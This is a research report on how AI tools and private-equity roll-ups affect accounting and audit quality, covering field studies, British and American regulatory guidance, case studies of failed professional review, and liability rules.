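Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT published the main field study in 2025. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. A company that sells AI accounting software also gave them records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the software sorts transactions into accounts, summarises contracts, flags anomalies and attaches a confidence score to its recommendations.

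Almost all the surveyed accountants were customers of that company, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the paper at length. They may therefore be keener on technology than most accountants, although only about 10% used AI in their daily work and another 10% had never tried it.

| Measure | AI users compared with non-users |
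|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower for heavy users |
| Time to close the monthly books | 7.5 days shorter |
| Number of different accounts used in the ledger | 12% more |

Closing the books, which means completing a client's records for the month, took about three weeks on average. AI users finished about two weeks after the month ended. The last row measures detail, such as whether an accountant puts all staff costs under payroll or splits them into bonuses, benefits and meals.

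These four results are associations. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), the registration for a planned experiment, acknowledges that the firms in its data chose to use AI. An accountant who adopts new software early may already have been faster than her colleagues or had simpler clients.

The time saved on data entry is too small to explain the extra clients. An accountant without AI who serves 20 clients in a 40-hour week spends two hours on each. Heavy AI users spent about three and a half hours a week less on data entry. Saving that much time would let this accountant take on one or two more clients, but a 55% increase would be 11 more. AI may have sped up other work too, but AI users also logged more billable hours, and some of the difference probably existed before they adopted the software.

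AI users also spent more of their time on quality assurance, but each client's work could still get less checking if they served more clients. An accountant who used to spend four hours a week checking the work for 20 clients would need more than six hours to check the work for 31 as carefully.

Choi and Xie treat the faster close and the more detailed ledger as signs of better financial reporting. Both help a business owner see where the money went, but neither measures errors. Software that files a client dinner under staff meals adds detail to the ledger but makes it less accurate. Accountants may also close the books sooner because they check them less.

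Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the software's confidence was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. Choi and Xie also told CFO Dive that less experienced accountants may make the opposite mistake and ignore useful suggestions. Experienced accountants were also more selective about where they used AI. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which take more judgment.

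Experience also helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, which is consistent with the accounting result. The accounting result gives some support for showing reviewers how confident the AI is, at least when the reviewers are experienced. But a suggestion with a low confidence score may still be right, so accepting it isn't necessarily a mistake. To count the errors that got through, the researchers would need the correct answer for every transaction.

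The only causal evidence comes from a pilot experiment. Choi and Xie randomly gave some participants AI help with sorting transactions into accounts, and those participants worked faster and more accurately than the others. The registered plan for the full experiment was to have 50 accountants work with AI and 50 without it, and to survey another 200. The registry entry still listed the experiment as unfinished in April 2025.

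Even a large experiment of this kind would mostly provide evidence about bookkeeping. According to Murray, accountants had barely begun to use these tools for audits, tax strategy or valuation when Choi and Xie collected their data. AI has also improved much since then, so accountants today probably save more time and see fewer wrong suggestions. Nobody knows whether junior staff have become better at rejecting those that remain.

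### What the roll-ups' figures leave out

Current, Multiplier and General Catalyst give less explanation for their figures on time saved, cash flow and profit margins. Choi and Xie's results make Current's 50% rise in throughput easier to believe, since AI users in their study served 55% more clients. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 55% figure compares different accountants and the 50% figure is Current's estimate of its own progress.

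None of these companies appears to have published how many minutes its reviewers spend on a file, how many returns clients later had to amend, or how many notices they received from the tax authority, though the companies should already have most of this information. An amended return doesn't always mean the accountant made a mistake, because clients sometimes find a missing form after filing. But if the rate of amendments doubled after a practice installed AI, its owner would have good reason to investigate.

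Current also records every correction its accountants make. A fall in corrections could mean that the drafts are better or that reviewers are paying less attention, and review times would help to tell which. If corrections halved while reviewers still spent 40 minutes on each return, better drafts would be the more likely explanation, but that explanation would be less likely if review time had already dropped to ten minutes before corrections began to fall.

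### How the largest British audit firms approve their tools

Auditors cannot leave such questions entirely to the software's owner, because quality management rules require audit firms to use suitable technology. In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, examined how the six largest firms decide whether a tool is suitable. The review describes the procedures that BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC had in place in mid-2024.

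In the process the FRC calls certification, someone in the firm first proposes a tool and makes a business case for it. The firm then builds the tool, buys it or takes it from its global network, and specialists in audit methods help design it. Testers compare the tool's output with what they expected, or read its code. The tool's owner and the methods specialists sign it off, often after a pilot on a few audits. Most firms certify it again only if it changes, but one does so at least every three years.

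Only two of the six firms used the certification template to record a tool's limits, such as when auditors should not use it. The others said they covered these limits in training and guidance. But firms usually offered formal training only for widely used tools, so auditors using less common tools would have to find the limits in written guidance.

None of the six firms formally monitored how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the most widely used tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm reported usage against targets. Usage targets encourage auditors to use a tool, but not to check whether it suits a particular client.

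The FRC thinks these tools could improve audits significantly if they work reliably and auditors use them as intended. It encouraged the firms to develop ways to measure the tools' effect, and understood that they were looking to do so. The effect is hard to measure because teams may use a tool mainly on clients with tidy records, and because when an audit finds nothing wrong, it is hard to tell whether there was nothing to find. Testing teams with and without the tool on books that contain planted errors would avoid both problems.

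At the time, the firms used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots, so the findings mostly concern older software, like programs that flag unusual entries in a client's books. The firms acknowledged that their certification procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI, and they were planning changes.

Frequent updates will strain a process built around certifying a finished product. If an audit tool changed as often as Tax AI does, the firm would have to recertify it every few days or decide that most changes were too small to matter. These audit rules don't cover tax preparation software.

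### The FRC's guidance on generative AI and agents

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC described the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. It said that it was not responding to failures it had found in audits, and that human auditors remain accountable for the work.

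According to the FRC, a tool can harm an audit in three ways:

- The output may be wrong. The model may invent or omit information, distort its meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. In a system with several parts, one part can magnify a small error made by another.
- The auditor may misuse a sound output. If a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds, an auditor might take this for a summary of the whole contract and overlook an obligation that has nothing to do with leases.
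- The firm's method may not meet auditing standards even if the tool works and the auditor follows instructions. Software can examine every transaction but may give weaker evidence about each one than a person would get by testing a sample.

Firms can reduce the risk of wrong output by designing the system well, testing it before use, training staff and controlling how they use it, and having people review the results. The FRC lets firms trade these safeguards off against each other, so a firm may review a tool's output less if the tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it. A firm may even accept a tool that makes more errors than the alternatives if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find misstatements.

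That principle is sensible, because checking a reliable tool as closely as a poor one would be wasteful. But the firm both decides how much review it can safely drop and keeps the money it saves. The FRC sets no minimum review time and no minimum accuracy that a tool must reach in testing.

It does not reserve review for partners or licensed auditors either. Reviewers must be competent to find faults in the particular output, which may require knowledge of the client or specialist expertise. They should know the tool's usual faults and be aware of automation bias. They may also need to form their own view first, for instance by listing a client's main risks before reading the AI's list.

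In one of the FRC's two examples, a tool summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The other example, in which a tool chooses which sales contracts the auditor will test, leaves much more to the software. It works as follows:

1. The auditor uploads the contracts, and the software divides them into numbered passages so that it can cite them.
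2. A language model searches each contract for terms that may make it harder to record the revenue correctly. Specialists wrote its instructions in advance. Some of these terms are easy to recognise, such as a refund clause.
3. Other terms require judgment, such as whether the seller has made one promise or several. The model assesses these separately and asks the auditor if it is unsure.
4. The software combines the results into a risk score for each contract.
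5. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a set threshold and can see which terms raised the score.

By default, nobody checks how the software scored each contract. The auditor only considers whether the selection makes sense for this client and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts and recorded the revenue wrongly on 20. A random sample of 60 would include about one of the 20. If the tool selects 60 contracts that include 15 of the 20, the auditor is far more likely to find the problem. Nobody reads the other five, but an auditor with a random sample would probably have missed them too. Auditors often choose samples by risk already, so the real gain would be smaller than in this example.

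The specialists who choose the warning signs and set the threshold now make many of the judgments that auditors used to make. A higher threshold means fewer contracts to test, so whoever sets it also partly determines the audit's cost. In an alternative practice structure, those specialists may work for the investors' company. The FRC's example assumes that they work for the audit firm and care only about finding misstatements.

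### What British inspectors found

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers a year's inspections of 116 audits of listed companies, banks and other public interest entities. Inspectors judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. Professional bodies such as ICAEW inspect the same firms' audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes, using similar grades.

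| Audits in the top grades | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| FRC inspections, six largest firms | 86% | 83% |
| FRC inspections, other firms | 38% | 46% |
| Professional bodies' inspections, six largest firms | 90% | 92% |
| Professional bodies' inspections, other firms | 81% | 92% |

The FRC's results show a wide gap between large and smaller firms, but only 13 of the 116 audits were at firms outside the largest six. A single audit therefore changes the smaller firms' rate by almost eight percentage points. Size also does not fully explain the results, since the Big Four each scored 89% or more while BDO, also among the largest six, scored 50%.

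On the less complex audits that the professional bodies inspect, the smaller firms did as well as the largest. The FRC suggests the size and complexity of the audits may explain part of the difference. A roll-up that buys local firms with private clients is therefore not necessarily buying poor auditors, but it could get into trouble if it uses its new software and capital to compete for listed clients.

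The results provide very little evidence about generative AI, because inspectors saw limited use of it in these audits. They increasingly found older kinds of automation, such as software that scores transactions for risk or matches entries to evidence. The FRC reports that some firms have begun to use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the audit file, and it plans to review how the largest firms control this use.

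The inspectors most often criticized work on impairment, the question of whether an asset is still worth what the accounts say. They found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered it, usually because auditors had not sufficiently challenged the client's assumptions. When firms investigated the causes of their failures, they found that senior reviewers had got involved too late and that teams had relied too much on the previous year's work. These failures of professional review happened with little involvement from generative AI. Software that matches invoices won't correct them directly, but it could give senior staff more time to question the client if the firm doesn't use that time to take on more audits.

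The FRC raises concerns about private equity investment in accounting firms but does not compare inspection results by type of owner. It notes that investors can pay for technology and specialists, but that their debt could weaken a firm's ability to maintain quality. It calls the effect on fees and staffing uncertain. Since April 2026, firms that audit public interest entities have had to tell the FRC about planned outside investment as early as possible, which gives it a chance to ask questions before the deal is done.

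The FRC also publishes figures, which firms supply voluntarily, on staff workload and partners' involvement in audits. Over several years, these figures could show whether partners spend less time on audits after their firm takes on an investor or adopts AI. They will be less useful for smaller firms, because the FRC is reducing the scope of its inspections of those firms and inspects the quality management systems of firms outside the largest twelve only once every six years.

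### The position of the PCAOB

The PCAOB is still working out its approach to AI. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, believes AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Amendments the board adopted in 2024 cover the use of software to analyse a client's electronic records but do not deal specifically with generative AI.

QC 1000, a broader standard on audit firms' quality control, is due to take effect on December 15, and the PCAOB has published a Q&A to help firms prepare (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The standard will require firms to evaluate their quality control every year, including the technology they rely on. Its present form may not last, because Logothetis has announced plans to revamp both the standard and the inspection programme (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

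The PCAOB updated its agendas for standards, rules and research in October, after its first public consultation on them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

George Botic, the PCAOB board member who has said most about private equity and AI, warned in a 2025 speech that auditors could lose scepticism and judgment as they hand over more work to technology. He called for research on how to use technology without replacing human oversight, and proposed two public roundtables, one on private equity and one on AI. Holding them separately would make it easy to overlook firms where the investor also supplies the AI.

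### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to have measured errors in a roll-up's work before and after it installed AI. A simple comparison would not be enough, because the practice usually gets a new owner at about the same time. Researchers would need four groups of practices, as in this invented example of the share of filed returns that contain an error:

| | Without AI | With AI |
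|---|---|---|
| Owned by partners | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Owned by a roll-up | 2.4% | 2.3% |

They could then estimate

error rate = a + b × roll-up + c × AI + d × (roll-up × AI)

where "roll-up" and "AI" are each 1 if they apply to the practice and 0 if they don't. Here a is 2.0, the rate with neither. The owner adds 0.4 points (b), and the software removes 0.6 (c). The last term, d, is 0.5, which means that AI reduces errors by only 0.1 points in a roll-up, compared with 0.6 in a partnership. That might happen if the roll-up used the better drafts as a reason to shorten reviews. A study that followed only the roll-up's practices from before the purchase to after the installation would see errors rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, and might wrongly blame the software.

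The researchers would need the date each practice changed owners and the date it began using AI, and in some practices these dates would have to be far apart. For each return, they would need the client's original papers, the draft, the filed version, the software version, the time the reviewer spent and how many other returns she had that week. Without the last two, they could measure a change in errors but not tell whether workload had caused it.

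Independent accountants would then redo a sample of the returns without knowing who owned the practice or whether AI had drafted them. They would still miss any income the client forgot to mention. With the client's permission, researchers could find much of it in the tax authority's records of what employers and banks reported.

The main obstacle is that the accountants would have to redo about 25,000 returns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point difference in the example. Studying returns that often contain errors, such as those with rental properties, would be more practical. If error rates there were ten times as high and the differences grew in proportion, about 2,000 returns per group would be enough. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but one software fault can affect a whole practice, so the sample would also have to include many practices.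 A different AI system could check the returns first, leaving people to examine only the disagreements, but this might miss errors that both systems make.

A roll-up could make the AI half of the study much stronger by randomly choosing which of its practices get the software first. It probably can't install the system everywhere in the same week anyway, so randomizing the order would take little extra effort. Choi and Xie planned a staggered introduction like this for their experiment.

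Regulators could start by having audit inspectors record which AI tools the team used on each part of the file and how long senior staff spent reviewing the results. If teams had used generative AI on half of the 116 audits in one year of British inspections, regulators could probably detect a difference in the share with good grades only if it were about 20 percentage points or more. They could detect smaller differences with several years of records from both countries.

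Comparing practices with and without AI will get harder as more accountants adopt it. But roll-ups are still buying firms, and many of those firms do not yet use the group's software. If a roll-up saved the client papers and had outsiders check a sample of returns before installing its software at each firm, it would have a new baseline every tax season.

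## Cases in which professional review failed or was missing

Four public cases show in detail how professional review can break down. They involve a small American audit firm, a health insurer, a consulting report for the Australian government, and a start-up that helps companies pass security audits. None of them is an AI roll-up. Only in the Australian case has the firm admitted using AI, and the main claims about the start-up are still allegations.

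Cases can't show how often review fails, because the public record includes only failures that were large or odd enough for someone to expose. It leaves out bad drafts that reviewers sent back for correction and errors that reviewers missed and nobody ever noticed.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, an audit firm near Denver, took on more clients than it could handle, using methods much older than AI. Critics of private equity fear that investors will push audit firms to do this, but BF Borgers belonged to its founder, Benjamin Borgers.

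B F Borgers audited 80 listed companies in 2019 and 168 two years later, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). One partner was responsible for 147 audits in one year. If that partner worked 2,000 hours that year and spent them all on these audits, each got less than 14 hours. Listed companies also need an auditor to review their quarterly accounts.

Each audit needed a review by the partner in charge and a second by someone outside the team. Two people did about 96% of the second reviews. The inspectors thought that one seemed to know too little about accounting and auditing for the job, and the other too little about auditing. Both recorded their approval through a shared account, under the initials "DA". The partners whose work they were checking could use the same account.

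The SEC (2024), which regulates American securities markets, found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, copied the previous period's workpapers, changed the dates and presented them as the new audit. The files described planning meetings and reviews that never happened. At least 75% of the clients' filings from January 2021 to June 2023, the period the SEC examined, relied on work that broke the auditing standards. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* explains that Borgers gave one employee several usernames, and that employee signed each workpaper as the staff auditor, the partner and the second reviewer, all within seconds.

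These are the SEC's findings in a settled case. The firm and its owner neither admitted nor denied them, but agreed to pay a total of $14 million and to stop auditing companies that report to the SEC.

Regulators had known for years that Borgers's audits were poor. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in all seven audits they examined for a 2017 report, in eight of nine in 2019 and in all ten in 2021. Canada's audit regulator inspected two of the firm's audits in 2023, found significant faults in both and took enforcement action that November (CPAB 2024). Colorado's accountancy board fined Borgers $5,000 in early 2024 over audits of retirement plans. The SEC closed the audit business that May, about seven years after the 2017 PCAOB report.

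The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months to give the firm time to correct them. The PCAOB's report is dated December 2022, so investors could not have read about the partner with 147 audits before December 2023.

Regulators could have counted the audits Borgers signed, because American audit firms have to name, in a public database, the partner responsible for each audit of a listed company. The Irish Times' *US regulator shuts down Trump Media auditor over massive fraud* (2024) cites a research firm's count of more than 140 opinions that Borgers signed in a year, far more than any other accountant in the country. Ten of his firm's 50 staff were CPAs. Without a caseload limit, passing 50 or 100 opinions triggered no alert. A cap would have given regulators a reason to open his files much sooner, though it would not have shown that the files were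 copies.

The number of companies whose accounts were wrong is unknown. None of the ten clients restated its accounts as a result of the 2021 inspection, but inspectors see only the auditor's file and what the company has published. They did find mistakes that the auditors had missed, such as a wrong exchange rate in one audit. The team on that audit also noted that some entries in the client's books had no proper documents behind them and no appropriate business purpose, but it did not consider whether this raised the risk of fraud, and the review that should have acted on the warning sign was missing.

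A language model would make this kind of fraud harder to detect. An inspector can compare two years' files and see that only the dates differ. If the model wrote a new, plausible file for each client every year, the inspector would have to check the client's own records to find out that nobody had done the work.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files, and that one doctor had rejected 121,000 of them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total, according to the company's internal records.

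Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the billed test. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list. Otherwise, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director to sign. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Ordinary review would have been expensive. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to deny over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had cost a few hundred dollars to process,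 paying the claims would have been cheaper than having a doctor read them, so Cigna could save money only if the review took almost no time.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An outside reviewer overturned both decisions seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial, so the number of successful appeals doesn't measure how many of the other denials were wrong.

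Cigna disputes most of this account. It says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match. It adds that patients have already been treated by then, that most owe nothing extra if the claim is denied, and that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and not to its own profit (Cigna, 2023). The 94% figure matters for judging the whole system, but the dispute is about the other 6%, and Cigna does not say in its reply how long a doctor spends on those claims.

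Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Its insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors sent out the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plans' plain wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he doubted that anyone could oversee the software in 1.2 seconds per request.

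At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna did what the patients say. The judge looked at evidence on only one question, whether claims from three of the six plaintiffs had gone through PxDx. He found that they had not, so those three could no longer sue over the system itself. In August 2026, the two sides' lawyers, Morbey and Nicholson (2026), in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, proposed a timetable for deciding whether the two remaining plaintiffs may represent a wider class, with briefs running into March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

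Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no AI, and a list of matching codes is very basic. The case is more useful for thinking about AI roll-ups because of this, since the problem ProPublica describes came from how the company designed the work. If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors didn't need the file and never compared the software's answer with anything, so this was not automation bias. An accounting group could do the same by giving partners a screen of finished returns and a button to approve them all, and every return would still carry a licensed person's approval.

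### Deloitte Australia's invented references

In December 2024 Deloitte began reviewing an IT system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients, for instance by pausing their payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the review for A$440,000 and published Deloitte's report, which was dated 4 July 2025 and cited books and papers that did not exist.

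The report was consulting work, not an attest service, so the licensing rules for audits did not apply. Deloitte's reviewers and the officials who received the report were responsible for checking it, and both let the references through.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies welfare, noticed them because he knew the people cited. He found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. In emails that DEWR later released, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about the report and asked about works credited to Lisa Burton Crawford. The report had cited one of these works, a book on the welfare agency Centrelink, by page number.

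The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The Department of Finance then wrote to Deloitte asking for an explanation. The department had learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Australian Greens party's account of a Senate hearing.

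A corrected version replaced the report on 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces a news story, reports that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted and the reference list was rewritten. Deloitte admitted using AI, refunded A$97,587 (22% of the fee), and apologised to the department's head in a letter of 14 October (Deloitte, 2025).

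Anyone with a library catalogue can find out in a minute that a book doesn't exist, so it seems likely that no reviewer checked. An invented reference looks like a real one on the page, and a reviewer reading for sense and style has no reason to question it. A junior who had written the footnotes would have had the books open, or at least known which ones she hadn't read, so reviewers used to junior staff may skip a check they never needed before.

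Software can look up every reference automatically, so false references are easy to prevent. It is harder to tell what else the AI wrote. If a researcher reached a conclusion and then asked a model for supporting sources, removing the false ones leaves the conclusion as sound as it was. But a new reference list doesn't repair reasoning that the model supplied. The published corrections don't show whether the model supplied the reasoning or only the sources.

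Deloitte has no private equity owner and has more money for training and quality control than almost any firm a roll-up might buy, so the case is evidence that size and resources are not enough to make AI-assisted work safe. The discovery also depended heavily on publication. Rudge could read the report because the government had put it on a website, much as opposing lawyers can look up citations in the cases where courts have sanctioned lawyers for inventing them. Tax returns and private companies' audit files do not have outside readers who could check them in this way.

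### Quick security reports and Delve

A company that stores other businesses' data usually has to show them that it keeps the data safe. Many do so with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Issuing the report is an attest service, so only a licensed firm may sign it. A Type II report is more demanding because the auditor has to test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

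The company that pays for the report wants a clean opinion quickly, because it may lose a sale without one. Its customers, like lenders who rely on an audit, have no say in who does the work, and many only check that a report exists. Software companies serve this demand by collecting the evidence automatically, for example by recording who has access to each system, and passing it to an auditor. This can save a lot of time without harming the audit, but it can't shorten the months over which the auditor is supposed to observe the controls.

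Delve, a start-up that had backing from the American investor Y Combinator, is one of these companies. In a March 2026 post titled *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. According to the post, the firms that signed the reports were "certification mills" in India that operated through American shell companies.

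IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that the reports contained conclusions reached before the observation period had ended, and that they rated controls as effective despite missing evidence, such as proof that the company had reviewed who had access to its systems or tested its incident response.

The accuser relied on leaked documents. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports, and the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. The article gives prices of $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that also included other certifications. Captain Compliance is a vendor's blog and not a strong source, but if the prices are right, they leave little money for the auditor. If half of a $6,000 package went to an auditor who charges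 $200 an hour, it would pay for 15 hours of work on a report covering several months of a company's security.

Delve denies the accusations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and what the accuser calls pre-filled evidence is standard templates. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, described the matter as disputed and still unfolding. The claims remain allegations, unlike the SEC's findings about BF Borgers.

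Part of Delve's defence is plausible. A template that reads "the company reviews access every quarter" and leaves room for the date and the reviewer's name is normal and useful. Even a draft with the conclusion already filled in proves little if the auditor then tests the controls and changes the draft where they fail. An investigator could check this by comparing the drafts with the signed reports. If auditors had tested hundreds of companies, some of the drafts should have changed, because some young companies miss quarterly access reviews. Hundreds of signed reports with the same wording and no exceptions would be strong evidence that nobody had tested the controls.

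The auditors are responsible as a matter of licensing, but that doesn't refute the accusation. Even if Delve never issued a report, the auditors may have signed whatever its platform produced. A small audit firm that gets most of its clients through one platform has an obvious reason not to send reports back. Auditors in an alternative practice structure depend on the investors' company in a similar way. But such dependence can arise without any ownership, so rules about who may hold shares in an audit firm would not prevent it.

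Peer review is supposed to cover SOC 2 reports, but a firm that signs several hundred a year could issue about a thousand between reviews.

### Who caught the errors

| Case | Who exposed the failure | How long it took | AI | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF Borgers | Audit regulators | About seven years from a damning inspection report to closure | None reported | Founder |
| Cigna (disputed) | Former employees and leaked records, through journalists | More than ten years after the system began | Code-matching software, not AI according to Cigna | Stock-market investors |
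| Deloitte Australia | An outside academic, through a journalist | Seven weeks from the report's date | Yes, by Deloitte's admission | Partners |
| Delve (alleged) | An anonymous whistleblower with leaked files | Unknown | Automated platform, AI's role unclear | Start-up investors |

The paying clients exposed none of these failures. More than 300 companies used BF Borgers over two and a half years, and some may have been glad to have an auditor who asked few questions. The Australian officials published the report they had bought. Van Terheyden suspected that nobody had read his file, but he could see only one denial out of hundreds of thousands. Only the internal records showed the pattern. A client of an accounting roll-up would be in the same position, because she sees only her own return.

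Insiders knew about these problems before the public did. At BF Borgers, the employee who signed under several names must have known that the reviews were false. At Cigna, some executives wondered whether such fast denials were legal. One told ProPublica that they sent the idea to the lawyers, who approved it. Two of the doctors who later spoke to ProPublica asked for anonymity because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Such agreements may also keep an accountant from speaking openly about a caseload she thinks is unsafe.

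Only regulators had the right to open private files, and at BF Borgers they found the problem repeatedly before anyone stopped it. The academic was by far the fastest, but he needed a public document with claims that a stranger could check. Most of a roll-up's work is private, so a former employee or a series of tax authority notices is more likely to expose its errors than an outside reader is.

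Failures of review take time to become public, and AI roll-ups are only about three years old. BF Borgers kept signing audits for years after inspectors had found all of its sampled audits deficient. A roll-up with equally bad review could easily have a clean public record today.

More encouragingly, the failures in all three high-volume cases left dates and times behind. BF Borgers' software recorded three sign-offs within seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many claims they had cleared. If the accusations against Delve are true, some conclusions predate the evidence they describe. Regulators could have seen that something was wrong without redoing any audits or reading any medical files.

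AI systems that draft tax returns can easily keep the same kind of record, including when the accountant opened the draft, which sources she looked at and when she approved it. A dishonest firm could defeat the check by leaving files open, and a long review can still miss an invented book. But in the first year, a board that asked for these logs when renewing a firm's permit could find a partner who approves 50 returns in ten seconds.

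## Who is liable when AI-assisted work is wrong

The Australian government got part of its money back from Deloitte because it had a contract with the firm. Many people who depend on licensed work have no contract with the professional. A bank that lends based on a borrower's audited accounts usually learns that they were wrong only after the borrower has run out of money. To recover its loss, the bank has to find someone who owed it a legal duty and can also pay, but in an AI roll-up these may be different companies.

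Suppose a furniture distributor wants to borrow $5 million from a bank. Licensed accountants own the firm that audits the distributor, but the firm leases its staff and software from a services company in which an investor holds 60%. The services company built the audit tool on a language model licensed from an AI developer. To check whether the distributor's customers paid what they owed, the tool should compare the payments with bank statements. Instead it uses a report written by the distributor's own managers, a mistake that AI models also made in Huang and colleagues' tests. The tool finds nothing wrong, although $3 million of the sales never happened. The partner in charge spends 20 minutes on this part of the file and signs the opinion. A year later the distributor fails, and the bank loses $4 million.

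### What the bank has to prove

No special AI law covers this loss in England or, for the most part, in the United States, so the bank would sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the work fell below the professional standard, and that the substandard work caused the loss.

A lender that relies on a careless audit often can't sue the auditor, although the auditor's client can. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against a company's auditors. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York still lets a lender sue for negligence only if the auditor knew that this particular lender would rely on the accounts and had some dealings with the lender that showed it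 knew. Many other states use a looser test, under which an auditor owes a duty to a limited group that it knows will receive the accounts. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors in England owe no general duty to everyone who reads a company's accounts.

If the distributor told its auditor that the bank wanted the accounts for this loan, the bank could probably sue in most states, though in New York it might also need evidence of a meeting or a letter. If the distributor first approached the bank six months after the audit, the bank's claim would probably fail, however poor the audit was.

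The bank must also show that a competent review would, more likely than not, have found the false sales. Even careful reviewers miss many errors. If competent partners catch only 45% of a certain type of error, an audit firm can argue that a proper review would probably have missed it, and the bank may get nothing. A court would consider the particular error rather than an average, and a partner who asked for the bank statements would almost certainly have found this one. But the experiments with planted errors could help the defence if the missed error was subtler.

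It may also be unclear why the software went wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of English lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the panel expects experts to examine the prompts and run the system again under different conditions. They can do this only if the company kept the version it used at the time, and engineers may have changed a tool like Tax AI many times before anyone sues. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why a court couldn't hold a party liable for a material contribution to the harm when several parties contributed and no single contribution was decisive.

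### Relying on AI, and failing to use it

A professional is negligent if she does worse than a reasonably competent member of her profession would have done. The UKJT applies this test to professionals' use of AI as it would to any other tool, so using AI does not lower the standard. Professionals may fail the test if they don't investigate a system before buying it, don't understand its limits, or don't test it and supervise its use.

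The partner in the example would have a weak defence. Auditors generally treat evidence from outside the client as more reliable than the client's own reports, and she could have seen in the file which document the tool had used. Her defence would be much stronger if the tool had used the right bank statements but misread one, the firm had tested the tool on hundreds of statements, and she had checked a sensible sample herself. A court might then find that nobody at the audit firm was negligent. The bank would have lost just as much money, but could recover it only if it had a claim against one of the other companies.

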